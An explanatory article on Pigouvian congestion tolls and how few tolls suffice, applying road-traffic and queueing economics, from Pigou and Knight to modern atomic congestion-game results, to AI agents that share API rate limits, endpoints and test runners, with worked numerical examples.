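# Pigouvian tolls on resources shared by AI agents, and how few tolls are enough

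## Why agents that share a resource slow each other down

A Pigouvian toll is a charge for using a resource that slows down as more users join, equal to the extra delay that one more user causes all the others. It is named after the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who in 1920 described two roads between the same two places, one wide and slow, the other narrow and quick until it fills. Every driver takes the narrow road because it is never slower than the wide one, so it fills and the drivers together lose more time than they need to. Theorists later studied the problem in road traffic and computer networks. It now also affects AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly calling other software, because large numbers of them use the same servers and tools at once.

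### What AI agents share

The most obvious shared resource is the model itself. It runs on a provider's servers, and agents send requests to it at an address called an endpoint. Providers ration access through the API (the interface by which one program uses another), mostly by capping requests per minute and tokens per minute. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

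Anthropic applies these caps to a whole organization, according to *Rate limits*, its published terms for Claude models. All of an organization's agents therefore draw on one pool, and a request beyond the cap returns an error. The standard caps for Claude Fable 5.2 start at 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. Split evenly among 200 agents, the output cap allows each one 500 tokens a minute, about a page of text. An organization can also cap its own workspaces. If its total is 40,000 input tokens a minute, for instance, it can limit one workspace to 30,000 so that the others always have some left.

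Besides the rate limit, coding agents that work in parallel compete for network connections, which an endpoint limits, and for the quota on an API key, the credential under which the provider bills (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026, *HiveMind*). Software teams also share test runners, machines that build a program and run its tests whenever a person or agent proposes a change. The code host GitHub allows an account 20 jobs at a time on its standard runners under its free plan, 60 under its team plan and 500 under its enterprise plan.

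Agents working for different people can also share a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes test settings in which researchers' agents draw on one overnight token budget, patients' agents book from one full clinic calendar, and programmers' agents wait for one or two test runners. In each setting, the group did worse than when a single agent served everybody.

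### Why the delay stays out of an agent's own choice

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit whose open-source projects share 900 runner slots at GitHub, reached that limit in 2026. Thomson, of its infrastructure team, replied to a May 22 message from the Superset project that all 900 slots were busy and that Superset alone had completed nearly 500 runs in the past hour, some as long as 25 minutes. The foundation told its projects in *Inside Infra June 2026* that builds that run too often or too long keep other projects from running theirs. Economists call such a harm, which falls on people who had no part in the decision, an externality.

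A project that halves its runs bears all the inconvenience of checking its code less often but gets only a small share of the waiting time saved across the foundation. So it has little reason to cut down, however reasonable its developers are. The infrastructure team still asked the heaviest users to run less. A G., replying to one such request of June 12, expected new agentic tools to raise demand so fast that asking would not be enough.

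Another answer is to add capacity, as GitHub is doing. It set out in October 2025 to increase capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 had decided it needed to prepare for thirty times its scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. But capacity takes time to build, and adding it doesn't make users account for the delays they cause others.

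Agents can get in each other's way even when a resource has enough capacity for all of them. On April 15, 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started eleven coding agents on one API key. Three failed midway with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens, although the API could have served all eleven one after another. They estimate that a gap of five seconds between agents would have prevented all three failures. An agent working alone does best to send each request as soon as it is ready, but the eleven agents interfered with each other by all doing so at once. On a simulated API with a limit of 50 requests a minute, five uncoordinated agents all finished their work, but when ten ran, all of them failed.

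*Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) models n agents that each choose how much to draw from a resource of fixed capacity. Each unit is worth 1 to the agent that draws it. Once total demand exceeds capacity, each further unit does damage β, split equally among all n agents. The paper's experiments use five agents and β = 1.6. An agent that draws one more unit from the overloaded resource therefore gains 1 and bears 1.6/5 = 0.32 of the damage, for a net gain of 0.68. The other four lose 0.32 each, or 1.28 together, so the group is 0.60 worse off. An agent gains by drawing more from the overloaded resource as long as β is smaller than n. Adding agents strengthens this incentive, because each then bears a smaller share of the damage it causes.

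### Load and delay

Here, a resource is anything several agents use at once whose service worsens as use increases. Its load, x, is the number of agents using it or the amount of traffic on it. Its delay function, c(x), is the delay each user experiences when the load is x.

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, in effect measured three delay functions for one model. Their tutoring system passes each student's question through four agents that run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replayed about 100 real questions at fixed numbers of simultaneous users, from 1 to 50, in each of three classes of service: capacity reserved for them, a priority queue at 1.8 times the standard price, and the standard pool that all customers share. The median response times, in seconds, were as follows.

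| Simultaneous users | Reserved capacity | Priority queue | Standard pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

When the reserved endpoint goes from 20 users to 30, the ten newcomers see a response time of 5.7 seconds and decide whether to accept it. They don't see that the 20 existing users now wait 1.7 seconds longer each, or about 34 seconds in total for every round of questions (the sum is rough because these times are medians). The standard pool is harder to interpret because its response times fall between 20 and 30 users and then rise again. It also serves requests from outside the experiment, which the experimenters could not count. The priority queue hardly slows between 20 and 30 users, partly because its requests go ahead of standard ones, so standard customers presumably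 do some of the waiting instead.

A late answer can also do harm beyond the time spent waiting. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, sent bursts of requests to a small open model on a single graphics chip. Going from 8 simultaneous requests to 56 tripled the server's total output, an apparent gain for its operator. But each answer that involved reasoning was generated at about half the speed, and the share that arrived within a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The delay function c(x) can include this harm if it counts the damage from a late answer as well as the seconds of delay. Such functions tend to stay flat for a while and then rise steeply, as with the rate limit that five agents stayed under and ten exceeded.

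### Ten agents and two endpoints

Ten agents each have to send their work to one of two endpoints. Endpoint A has a delay of 10 at any load. Endpoint B's delay equals its load, so one agent alone on B waits 1 and ten agents on B wait 10 each. The priority queue and the reserved capacity in the measurements above are roughly such a pair. The agents are alike and know the delays, and each cares only about its own delay.

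The social cost is the sum of all agents' delays. A resource with load x adds x · c(x) to it, because each of its x users bears c(x). An agent that needs several resources, say a model endpoint and then a test runner, bears the delays of all of them added together. Here each agent needs just one endpoint. With x agents on B and the other 10 − x on A, the social cost is

10 · (10 − x) + x · x = 100 − 10x + x².

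If the agents move from A to B one by one, the agent that brings the load on B to x saves 10 − x, because its wait goes from 10 to x. The x − 1 agents already on B each wait 1 longer.

| Agents on B | Delay on B | What the last to join saves itself | What it costs the others | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 91 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 76 |
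| 8 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 84 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 100 |

The social optimum is the division of agents with the lowest social cost. It puts five agents on each endpoint. Five wait 10 and five wait 5, for a total of 50 + 25 = 75. A sixth agent joining B would shorten its own wait by 4 but lengthen the wait of each of the five others there by 1, so the total would rise by 1.

The sixth agent still moves, because it considers only the 4 it saves. The seventh, eighth and ninth also move, since each shortens its own wait. The moves stop at an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing its choice alone. With nine agents on B, the one left on A waits 10 and would still wait 10 if it switched, while the nine on B wait 9 and would wait 10 on A. This is an equilibrium with a social cost of 9 · 9 + 10 = 91. Having all ten on B is also an equilibrium, since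 everyone waits 10 and would still wait 10 after going back to A. Its social cost is 10 · 10 = 100. There are no other equilibria, because with eight or fewer agents on B, an agent on A could switch and wait at most 9.

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum, here 100/75 = 4/3. Moving from the equilibrium at 100 to the optimum hurts no one, since five agents wait as long as before and five wait half as long. Moving from the equilibrium at 91 would leave four of the nine agents on B slightly worse off, because they would switch to A and wait 10 instead of 9, while the other five would wait only 5.

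The example is a finite (or atomic) game, which has a countable number of agents, each of which changes the load it joins. Much of the theory instead uses a continuum (or nonatomic) game, in which each agent is too small to affect the load. Suppose ten units of such traffic face the same two endpoints. If B's delay is 9, an agent on A can now switch and get a delay of 9, because its arrival adds nothing. The equilibrium with a social cost of 91 therefore disappears, and traffic keeps moving to B until its delay is 10 and the social cost is 100. The optimum stays at 75. Eleven coding agents on one API key are clearly a finite game, but thousands of small requests at a public endpoint are more like a continuum.

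The highest possible price of anarchy depends on the model. If every delay function is a straight line that does not fall as load rises, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any continuum game, so the example with two endpoints is already the worst case. In finite games it can reach 5/2. Steeper functions do more harm in both. Suppose the delay on B were 10 · (x/10)¹⁰, which stays close to zero up to a load of about 6 and then rises quickly to the same 10. In the continuum game all traffic would still end up on B, at a social cost of 100. The optimum would keep about 2.1 of the 10 units on A and reduce the social cost to about 28, so the price of anarchy would be roughly 3.5.

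A toll is a cost to the agent that pays it, but it does not count towards the social cost because someone else receives the money. Suppose the owner of B charges each of five users 2, with money and delay measured in the same units. The users are 10 worse off and the owner is 10 better off, so the total over everybody is unchanged. The 75 units of waiting do count towards the social cost, because nobody receives the time that the agents lose. Users may still care a lot about who keeps the money, and a toll can lower the social cost while leaving them no better off.

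At the optimum, the five agents on A each wait 10, but any one of them would wait only 6 after switching to B. They will not stay on A unless something makes B more expensive, and a toll can do that. It remains to show whether tolls can bring about the total wait of 75, and how many endpoints, tools and runners need one in a large system, where somebody has to work out and collect every charge.

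## Charging each user for the delay it causes, 1920–1969

Pigou's example of two roads takes up one short paragraph of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), quoted in full in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013). If nobody intervenes, carts divide between the roads until a typical cart has equal trouble on either. Moving a few carts off the crowded road may then save those still on it a great deal of trouble while adding only a little on the other. Pigou wrote that a tax on the crowded road could bring about this shift but "must be rightly chosen", and he didn't explain how to choose it.

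As McDonald shows, Pigou used traffic to illustrate his broader claim that competition makes any industry with rising costs grow too large, even one that does no uncompensated harm. He discussed such harms elsewhere in the book, including London's smoke, but did not count traffic among them. The broader claim was wrong because one group's higher costs can be another's gain. When a growing industry drives up the price of land, for instance, landowners gain what producers lose. But nobody gains the time that drivers lose on a crowded road, so the traffic example does support a tax, though not for Pigou's reason.

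### Knight's private owner

The example of the wide road and the narrow road comes from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924), he argued that the narrow road needed an owner rather than a tax, because an owner trying to maximize revenue would charge the right toll.

The two endpoints from the earlier example, with a delay of 10 on A and x on B, show why. If x of the ten units of traffic use B, each saves 10 − x by not using A, so that is the most the owner of B can charge. The owner's revenue is

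x · (10 − x) = 10x − x².

Revenue is highest at x = 5, where the toll is 5 and the revenue is 25. The social cost is 100 − 10x + x², so revenue always equals 100 minus the social cost. An owner who maximizes revenue therefore also minimizes the social cost, without meaning to.

Pigou dropped the two roads from later editions. Salant and Seegert (2015), in *Private Access Fees and Congestion*, think he gave in too quickly. They show that Knight's argument works for any number of congestible roads, each with its own owner, if some users stay on a free alternative whose delay never changes, as A's does. When an owner changes a toll, users move only between that owner's road and the free one, so the other owners' roads are unaffected.

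The argument fails without such an alternative. An owner who cuts the toll must then draw users from a rival's road. That road speeds up as they leave, so the owner must cut the toll further to attract each additional user. For two roads, Salant and Seegert find that the owner of road 1 charges x₁ · (c₁′ + c₂′), which is more than the correct toll of x₁ · c₁′. Here x₁ is the load on road 1, and c₁′ and c₂′ are the rise in delay on each road per unit of extra load.

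Suppose B competes with an endpoint C whose delay is twice its load, and ten units of traffic must use one or the other. With no tolls, about 6.7 units use B and the social cost is 66.7, which is the optimum. By Salant and Seegert's formulas, private owners would charge about 16.7 on B and 13.3 on C, which would reduce use of B to 5.6 and raise the social cost to 70.4. Private tolls don't raise the social cost if the two endpoints are identical, and the inefficiency disappears in the limit of a very large economy. Salant and Seegert suggest that a government could help by providing an alternative that doesn't slow down, such as a frequent train. These conditions matter for AI agents because private firms own most of the APIs that agents use.

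### What an equilibrium minimizes

In 1952, Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* exactly defined the two outcomes that Pigou had compared. Wardrop proposed two criteria for forecasting how traffic would divide among several routes after a road improvement. Under the first, all routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker, so "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". This is the equilibrium of a continuum game. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible, which is the social optimum.

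Wardrop also derived a condition for the optimum. If q vehicles an hour use a route that takes time t, their total travel time is q · t, and the rate at which this total rises with q must be the same on every route in use. Otherwise, moving some traffic to another route would save time. The rate equals t + q · t′, which is an additional driver's own journey time plus the delay that driver causes the others, but drivers compare only t when they choose a route. In Wardrop's one worked example, with three hypothetical routes, the optimum was not much better than the equilibrium.

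Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) extended the analysis to whole road networks in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND Corporation report that became a book in 1956. They showed that when delays never fall as load rises, an equilibrium among self-interested drivers is a division of traffic that minimizes the sum of ∫c over all resources, rather than the total delay. For each resource, ∫c is the area under its delay function from zero to its current load.

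Moving a tiny amount of traffic from A to B changes the sum by B's delay minus A's delay, multiplied by the amount moved. So the sum falls if the move shortens that traffic's delay and rises if it lengthens it. When no move can lower the sum, no user has a reason to switch. Game theorists now call such a function a potential, because it changes by exactly what a switching agent gains or loses.

With x units on B, the area for A is 10 · (10 − x) and the area for B is x²/2. The potential is therefore

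100 − 10x + x²/2.

The sum of the areas under the delay functions, 100 − 10x + x²/2, is lowest at x = 10, where everyone uses B. The social cost, 100 − 10x + x², is lowest at x = 5. The two differ because the area under B's delay function includes only the delay each unit meets when it joins, and omits the extra delay it causes those already there.

### Deriving the toll

The marginal-cost toll supplies the missing delay. If a little more traffic, dx, joins a resource with load x, the delay rises by c′(x) · dx for each of the x units already there. Per unit of new traffic, the harm to the others is

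t(x) = x · c′(x).

Beckmann and colleagues described the toll in the same way, as the increase in the average user's cost from one more unit of traffic, multiplied by the total flow. Their result about areas leads quickly to a proof that the toll works:

1. Users who pay a toll compare c(x) + t(x) rather than c(x) alone. An equilibrium with tolls therefore minimizes the sum of the areas under c(x) + t(x).
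2. With t(x) = x · c′(x), each user's full cost is c(x) + x · c′(x). By the product rule of calculus, this is the rate at which x · c(x) rises with x.
3. The area under that rate, from zero to the current load, is x · c(x) itself. This is the total delay on the resource.
4. Adding up x · c(x) over all resources gives the social cost. The equilibrium with tolls therefore minimizes the social cost, which makes it the social optimum.

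Steps 1 and 4 require that c(x) + x · c′(x) never falls as load rises. If it falls somewhere, the optimum is still an equilibrium under the tolls, but there may be worse equilibria too. The proof also covers agents that use several resources in turn, since they pay the toll on each. A resource's toll depends only on its own load and delay function, so the operator of a test runner can calculate the runner's toll without knowing which model endpoint the agents called first.

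On endpoint B, c′(x) = 1, so the toll is x. A user of B therefore bears a total of 2x, half in delay and half in toll, compared with 10 on A. These totals are equal at x = 5, where the toll is 5 and the social cost is 75.

A toll fixed at 5, whatever the load, gives the same result as long as conditions don't change. If A slows from 10 to 14, the optimum puts 7 units on B, at a social cost of 91. A toll that varies with load rises to 7 and achieves this. A toll fixed at 5 leaves 9 units on B, and the social cost is 95, which is still better than the 100 without any toll. The transport economist Alan Walters, who revived the two-road example in 1954, made a similar compromise. He thought the ideal tax would vary by road and time of day, but that a yearly licence for driving in central London during working hours would be a step forward. London introduced a charge much like it in 2003.

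Before the toll on B, each of the ten units waited 10. With the toll, five wait 10 on A, and the other five wait 5 on B and pay 5, so delay plus toll is still 10 for everyone. Total delay falls by 25, and the whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll.

The economist William Vickrey published a model of rush hour in 1969. *Congestion Pricing, Carpooling, and Commuter Welfare* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2025) presents a version in which 7,200 commuters want to cross a bottleneck between 8 and 9 in the morning, but only 60 cars a minute can pass. They queue for a total of 144,000 minutes, worth $28,800. A toll that varies through the morning can eliminate the queue, but commuters then spend as much on tolls as the time they save is worth. They gain only if they get the revenue back or change their behavior in some further way, such as carpooling. Two people who share a car can split the toll,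 whereas in a queue each would sit through the full delay. If the inconvenience of sharing is small, every commuter gains from the toll even if the government destroys the revenue.

### Queues and the cost of running near capacity

An API resembles a queue more than a road. Requests arrive at irregular times, and a server works through them. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate of x a second, and a single server can handle μ a second on average, with service times that also vary at random. The mean delay, including the time the server spends on the request, is

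c(x) = 1/(μ − x).

Wardrop's formula for journey time on a road has the same form. Differentiating gives c′(x) = 1/(μ − x)², so the toll is x/(μ − x)².

A server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 8 has a mean delay of 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 seconds. One more request delays the others by a total of 8/(10 − 8)² = 2 seconds, four times the delay its sender experiences. This ratio rises as the server gets busier.

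| Requests per second | Mean delay (seconds) | Delay one more request causes others (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 38 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 990 |

An extra request occupies this server for a tenth of a second on average. If the server would soon have been idle anyway, the extra request delays only a few later ones before the idle time makes up for it. Near capacity, idle time is rare, so the extra request delays many more. At 8 requests a second, the total harm is the same as delaying 20 other requests by a tenth of a second each, and at 9.5 it is the same as delaying 380.

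The toll users pay can be much lower than these figures suggest, because the toll reduces the load. Suppose 12 requests a second can go either to this server or to another whose delay is always 1 second. Without a toll, 9 go to this server, which then also takes 1 second, and one more request would add a total of 9 seconds to the others' delay. At the optimum, only about 6.8 go there, each waiting 0.32 seconds and paying a toll worth 0.68 seconds. The total delay over all 12 requests falls from 12 seconds to about 7.3. If the operator set the toll at 9 seconds, the harm measured without a toll, every request would go to the other server.

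These calculations apply to users who know the average delay but can't see the queue. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) considers customers who can see it. Each arrives at a single server, counts those ahead, and either joins or leaves for good. Service is worth R to every customer, and time in the system costs C per unit. A customer with i others ahead expects to spend i + 1 service times there, so joining is worthwhile if (i + 1) · C/μ is at most R. Customers ignore the delay they cause for those who arrive later, so in general too many join.

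The table below applies Naor's formulas to a server where requests arrive, on average, as fast as it can handle them. Each answer is worth 9, and waiting for one service time costs 1. The gains are averages per service time.

| Toll per request | Most requests in the system | Total gain | Part that goes to the toll collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.60 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 5.25 | 4.50 |
| 7 | 2 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

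With no toll, a customer who finds eight requests ahead just breaks even and joins. A toll of 6 deters anyone who finds more than two ahead, which produces the largest total gain. Any toll above 5 and up to 6 would have the same effect on the queue, as would a rule limiting it to three requests. But an owner who wants the most revenue charges 7. Naor proved that such an owner never charges too little in this model and often charges too much. Here the toll of 7 still produces a much larger total gain than no toll, although the customers keep only 0.33 of it.

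Knight's owner charged the right toll because it captured everything users gained from the road. Naor's owner can't do that with a single price, because customers who find the server idle would be willing to pay more than those who find a queue. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that the owner's toll equals the best toll if all customers value time equally and the owner can combine a fixed fee with a charge per use. If customers value time differently, the owner's toll may be too high, too low or correct.

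Naor also pointed out that a toll can help only if some customers can stay away. If every request has to go to the same server, a toll doesn't shorten the queue.

### What the proof assumes

The formula x · c′(x) assumes a newcomer is too small to change the delay it experiences itself. With ten whole agents, the fifth to join B adds a total of 4 to the other four agents' delays, not the 5 the formula gives, so the toll needs adjusting. The assumption also fails for a company that sends a large share of an endpoint's traffic.

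**Known delay functions.** The operator has to know both the delay and how steeply it rises with load. Near capacity, a small error in the capacity estimate greatly changes the calculated harm. If the server above receives 9.5 requests a second and its true capacity is 9.8 rather than 10, a 2% difference, the harm from one more request is about 106 seconds instead of 38. Users must also know the delays and tolls well enough to choose the cheapest option.

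Adding up seconds of delay measures the harm correctly only if a second costs every user the same. If a second costs one agent's owner a cent and another's a dollar, the toll should reflect how much the delayed users value their time, which the operator usually can't observe. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) lets users differ in how they value the available outcomes, for instance by preferring one charging station to another. Marginal-cost tolls still make the optimum an equilibrium, as long as delay costs everyone the same. When delay costs differ, *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices for several levels of priority in a queue. Users facing those prices choose the levels that maximize the value of the whole system.

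The proof requires a toll on every resource that slows down with use. Endpoint A needs none because its delay never changes. Without a toll, a congestible resource adds only the area under its delay function, rather than its total delay, to the sum that users minimize, so that sum no longer equals the social cost. Some other set of tolls may still produce the optimum, and Beckmann and colleagues had already recognized a practical reason to look for one in 1956, which was that charging on every congested road was impractical.

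## Tolls for a finite number of agents, 1973–2026

The toll x · c′(x) needs adjusting when each agent makes up a noticeable share of the load, as with eleven coding agents on one API key. *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973), by the American economist Robert Rosenthal, describes a game that fits such cases. His analysis leads to a version of the toll for a finite number of agents. This version makes the social optimum an equilibrium, as the original toll does for a continuum of agents, but it can leave other equilibria that are much worse.

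### Rosenthal's congestion game

A congestion game has a finite number of agents and resources. Each agent has a list of options, and each option is a set of resources. One coding agent might choose between endpoint A with test runner 1 and endpoint B with test runner 2, while another can use only runner 2. A resource e with k users delays each of them by c_e(k), and an agent's total delay is the sum of the delays on the resources it uses.

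Rosenthal proved that every such game has a pure equilibrium, in which each agent sticks to one option rather than choosing at random. Not every game has one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, at least one player could always do better by changing. The proof uses a finite version of the potential that Beckmann and colleagues found for road traffic:

Φ = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(x_e)],

where x_e is the load on resource e. If the users of a resource arrive one at a time, the terms in brackets are the delays they experience on arrival. The proof then follows a single agent as it switches:

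1. Suppose one agent changes its option and the others stay put. Resources that belong to both its old and its new option keep the same load, so their part of Φ stays the same.
2. On each resource the agent leaves, the last term, c_e(x_e), drops out of Φ. This is exactly the delay the agent had there.
3. On each resource it joins, Φ gains the term c_e(x_e + 1), which is the delay the agent has there now.
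4. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as the agent's own cost, and every switch that helps the agent making it lowers Φ.
5. The agents can arrange themselves in only finitely many ways, and no arrangement can recur while Φ keeps falling. If agents switch one at a time, and only when they gain, they must eventually stop. They stop where no agent can gain by switching, which is an equilibrium.

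In the example with ten agents, where endpoint A has a delay of 10 and endpoint B's delay equals its load, the potential with x agents on B is 10 · (10 − x) + x(x + 1)/2. It is lowest, at 55, when x = 9 and x = 10, which are the two equilibria found earlier.

The proof works only if agents move one at a time. Suppose A's delay were 9 and all ten agents were on B, waiting 10 each. Each would do better on A. If they all moved at once, each would then see an empty B and move back, and they could go on switching forever. Even when agents take turns, the proof gives no useful limit on how many moves they need, since the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of agents.

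Rosenthal's result also requires all agents to add the same load. If one agent's requests are a hundred times as long as another's, a pure equilibrium may not exist, although straight-line delay functions still guarantee one. Monderer and Shapley developed the general theory in *Potential Games* (1996) and proved a converse to Rosenthal's result: any finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game.

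Abdelraouf, Srivastava and Gupta (2026), in *Reward-Rate Congestion Games and Replicator—Dinkelbach Dynamics*, consider agents that maximize reward per unit of time, as an agent might if its owner judged it by tasks completed per hour. Such a game generally has no exact potential, because a ratio doesn't add up resource by resource as delays do. They recover one by charging a fixed ρ per unit of time, so that each agent maximizes its reward minus ρ times the time it takes. An equilibrium of this altered game is also an equilibrium of the original if every agent earns reward at the rate ρ.

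### A toll for whole agents

When an agent joins a resource and brings its load to k, each of the k − 1 others waits c(k) − c(k − 1) longer. The marginal-cost toll in a finite game is therefore

t(k) = (k − 1) · (c(k) − c(k − 1)).

All k users pay it, including those who came first, and a lone user pays nothing. Delay and toll together come to

c(k) + t(k) = k · c(k) − (k − 1) · c(k − 1),

which is the rise in the total delay on the resource when its load goes from k − 1 to k. To get the potential with tolls, add these amounts up for k = 1, 2, …, x. Each term cancels part of the next, and only x · c(x) remains, which is the total delay on the resource. Abdelraouf and colleagues use the same cancellation for rewards and times.

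With these tolls, the potential equals the social cost. The social optimum therefore minimizes the potential, so no agent can gain by switching, and the optimum is an equilibrium. This holds for delay functions of any shape. Each switch an agent makes for its own benefit also lowers the social cost by exactly what the agent gains.

With k agents on endpoint B, the toll is k − 1, and each agent bears a total of 2k − 1. The fifth agent to join bears 9, less than the 10 it would bear on A, but a sixth would bear 11. So five agents use B, as in the optimum.

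| Agents on B | Potential without tolls | Potential with tolls (the social cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 76 |
| 5 | 65 | 75 |
| 6 | 61 | 76 |
| 8 | 56 | 84 |
| 9 | 55 | 91 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 |

The continuum formula would charge 5 rather than 4 when five agents use B. Each of them would then bear 10 and be indifferent between the endpoints. Four agents on B, with a social cost of 76, would also be an equilibrium, because a fifth would gain nothing by joining. This small loss comes from using a formula meant for users of negligible size.

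A fixed toll can also produce the optimum here. With a toll of τ on B, the five agents there stay if 5 + τ is at most 10, and the five on A stay if 6 + τ is at least 10. Any τ from 4 to 5 meets both conditions. At exactly 4, however, there is also an equilibrium with six agents on B, because each bears 10 and would not lower its cost by moving to A. At exactly 5, there is also an equilibrium with four agents on B, because an agent moving there from A would still bear 10. Both of these extra equilibria have a social cost of 76. A toll of 4.5 avoids these ties, so the only equilibrium has five agents on B.

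### Equilibria that survive the toll

Under marginal-cost tolls, a state is an equilibrium if no agent can lower the social cost by switching alone. A better state may still exist, but reaching it requires two or more agents to switch. This can happen once agents have different options. If each agent needs just one resource and can use any of them, every equilibrium has the lowest possible social cost, provided each further user of a resource adds at least as much to its total delay as the one before.

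Suppose there are three endpoints, P, Q and R. P always has a delay of 2.5, R always has a delay of 1.5, and Q's delay equals its load. Agent 1 can use P or Q, and agent 2 can use Q or R. Only Q slows down with use, so only Q has a toll. The toll is 1 when both agents use Q and 0 otherwise.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Social cost | Equilibrium without the toll? | Equilibrium with the toll? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
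| P | Q | 3.5 | No | Yes |
| P | R | 4 | No | No |
| Q | Q | 4 | No | No |
| Q | R | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

Without the toll, the agents always end up at the optimum. If agent 1 starts on P and agent 2 on Q, agent 1 moves to Q, where it waits 2 instead of 2.5. Agent 2 then moves to R, where it waits 1.5 instead of 2. With the marginal-cost toll, agent 1's wait and toll on Q would total 3, so it stays on P, and agent 2 has no reason to leave Q. The toll adds a bad equilibrium to a game that had none because it charges agent 1 for the delay that agent 2 would suffer by staying on Q, although agent 2 would leave.

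Fotakis, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2010), in *On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Users*, call tolls weakly optimal if at least one equilibrium has the lowest total delay, and strongly optimal if every equilibrium does. In the example with ten agents, a fixed toll of exactly 4 is weakly optimal and a toll of 4.5 is strongly optimal. In their model, users can differ in how much they mind paying. Weakly optimal tolls still exist on any network where all users start from the same place, but strongly optimal tolls may not exist even when each user picks one of several parallel links and each link's delay increases linearly with its traffic. Agents that choose among several endpoints and whose owners have different budgets are in much the same position.

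Bad equilibria can also persist in a continuum if the harm from an extra user falls as load rises, for instance because a service is already so slow that one more user hardly matters. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) models a population that chooses between a public good, such as a road, and a costlier alternative. Everyone suffers from the congestion, and the planner doesn't know how much the alternative costs each person. A tax equal to the marginal harm makes the best level of use an equilibrium. But heavy use can also be an equilibrium, because one more user then adds little harm, so the tax is low and many people stay on the road. The social cost of that equilibrium can be any multiple of the optimum.

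A fixed tax is safer in this model. Let H be the largest marginal harm divided by the smallest. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a fixed tax at the geometric mean of these two harms keeps the social cost within √H times the optimum, and that no tax depending only on load can guarantee better. The Pigouvian tax guarantees only a factor on the order of H. If one more user does between 1 and 100 units of harm, a fixed tax of 10 keeps the social cost within 10 times the optimum, while the Pigouvian tax might allow close to 100 times. The result applies to a planner who cannot influence which equilibrium people reach.

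### What tolls guarantee in the worst case

Researchers usually measure how bad the surviving equilibria in a finite game can be by the highest price of anarchy that any game of that type can have. For straight-line delays without tolls, it is 5/2, a result that Chandan, Paccagnan and colleagues credit to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) in *Computing Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*.

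A game with three agents is enough to reach 5/2. Each agent has its own search tool and its own database, and the delay on each resource equals its load. An agent can use either its own two resources, or the other two agents' search tools and the next agent's database, going round in a circle. If all three use their own resources, each waits 1 + 1 = 2, and the social cost is 6. If all three take the alternative, each search tool has two users and each database has one, so each agent waits 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the social cost is 15, which is 5/2 times as high. This second state is an equilibrium because an agent that switched back alone would be the third user of its search tool and the second of its database, and would still wait 3 + 2 = 5.

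*Taxes for Linear Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos, 2010) began the study of tolls that reduce this figure. For straight-line delays, it gives fixed tolls that guarantee a factor of 2 if the toll-setter knows the whole game, including which agents can use which resources. The toll-setter must recalculate them whenever the game changes. The paper also gives fixed tolls that depend only on each resource's own delay function and guarantee a factor of 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15. An API operator could set these local tolls without knowing what else its customers use.

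*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) derives the best possible local tolls, both fixed and varying with load. It also shows that marginal-cost tolls give a worse guarantee than no tolls. The table gives the highest possible price of anarchy when delay functions are polynomials with no negative coefficients. Degree 1 means the functions are straight lines, and degree 2 also allows squares of the load.

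| Highest power of load | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best variable local toll | Tolls using knowledge of the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

When delay functions are straight lines, using knowledge of the whole game to set tolls improves the guarantee by less than 1% over local tolls. Fixed tolls do nearly as well as variable ones when delay functions are not too steep. For a delay of ax² + bx + c, the best fixed local toll is 3a, which limits the price of anarchy to 16/3 (about 5.33), compared with 9.58 without a toll.

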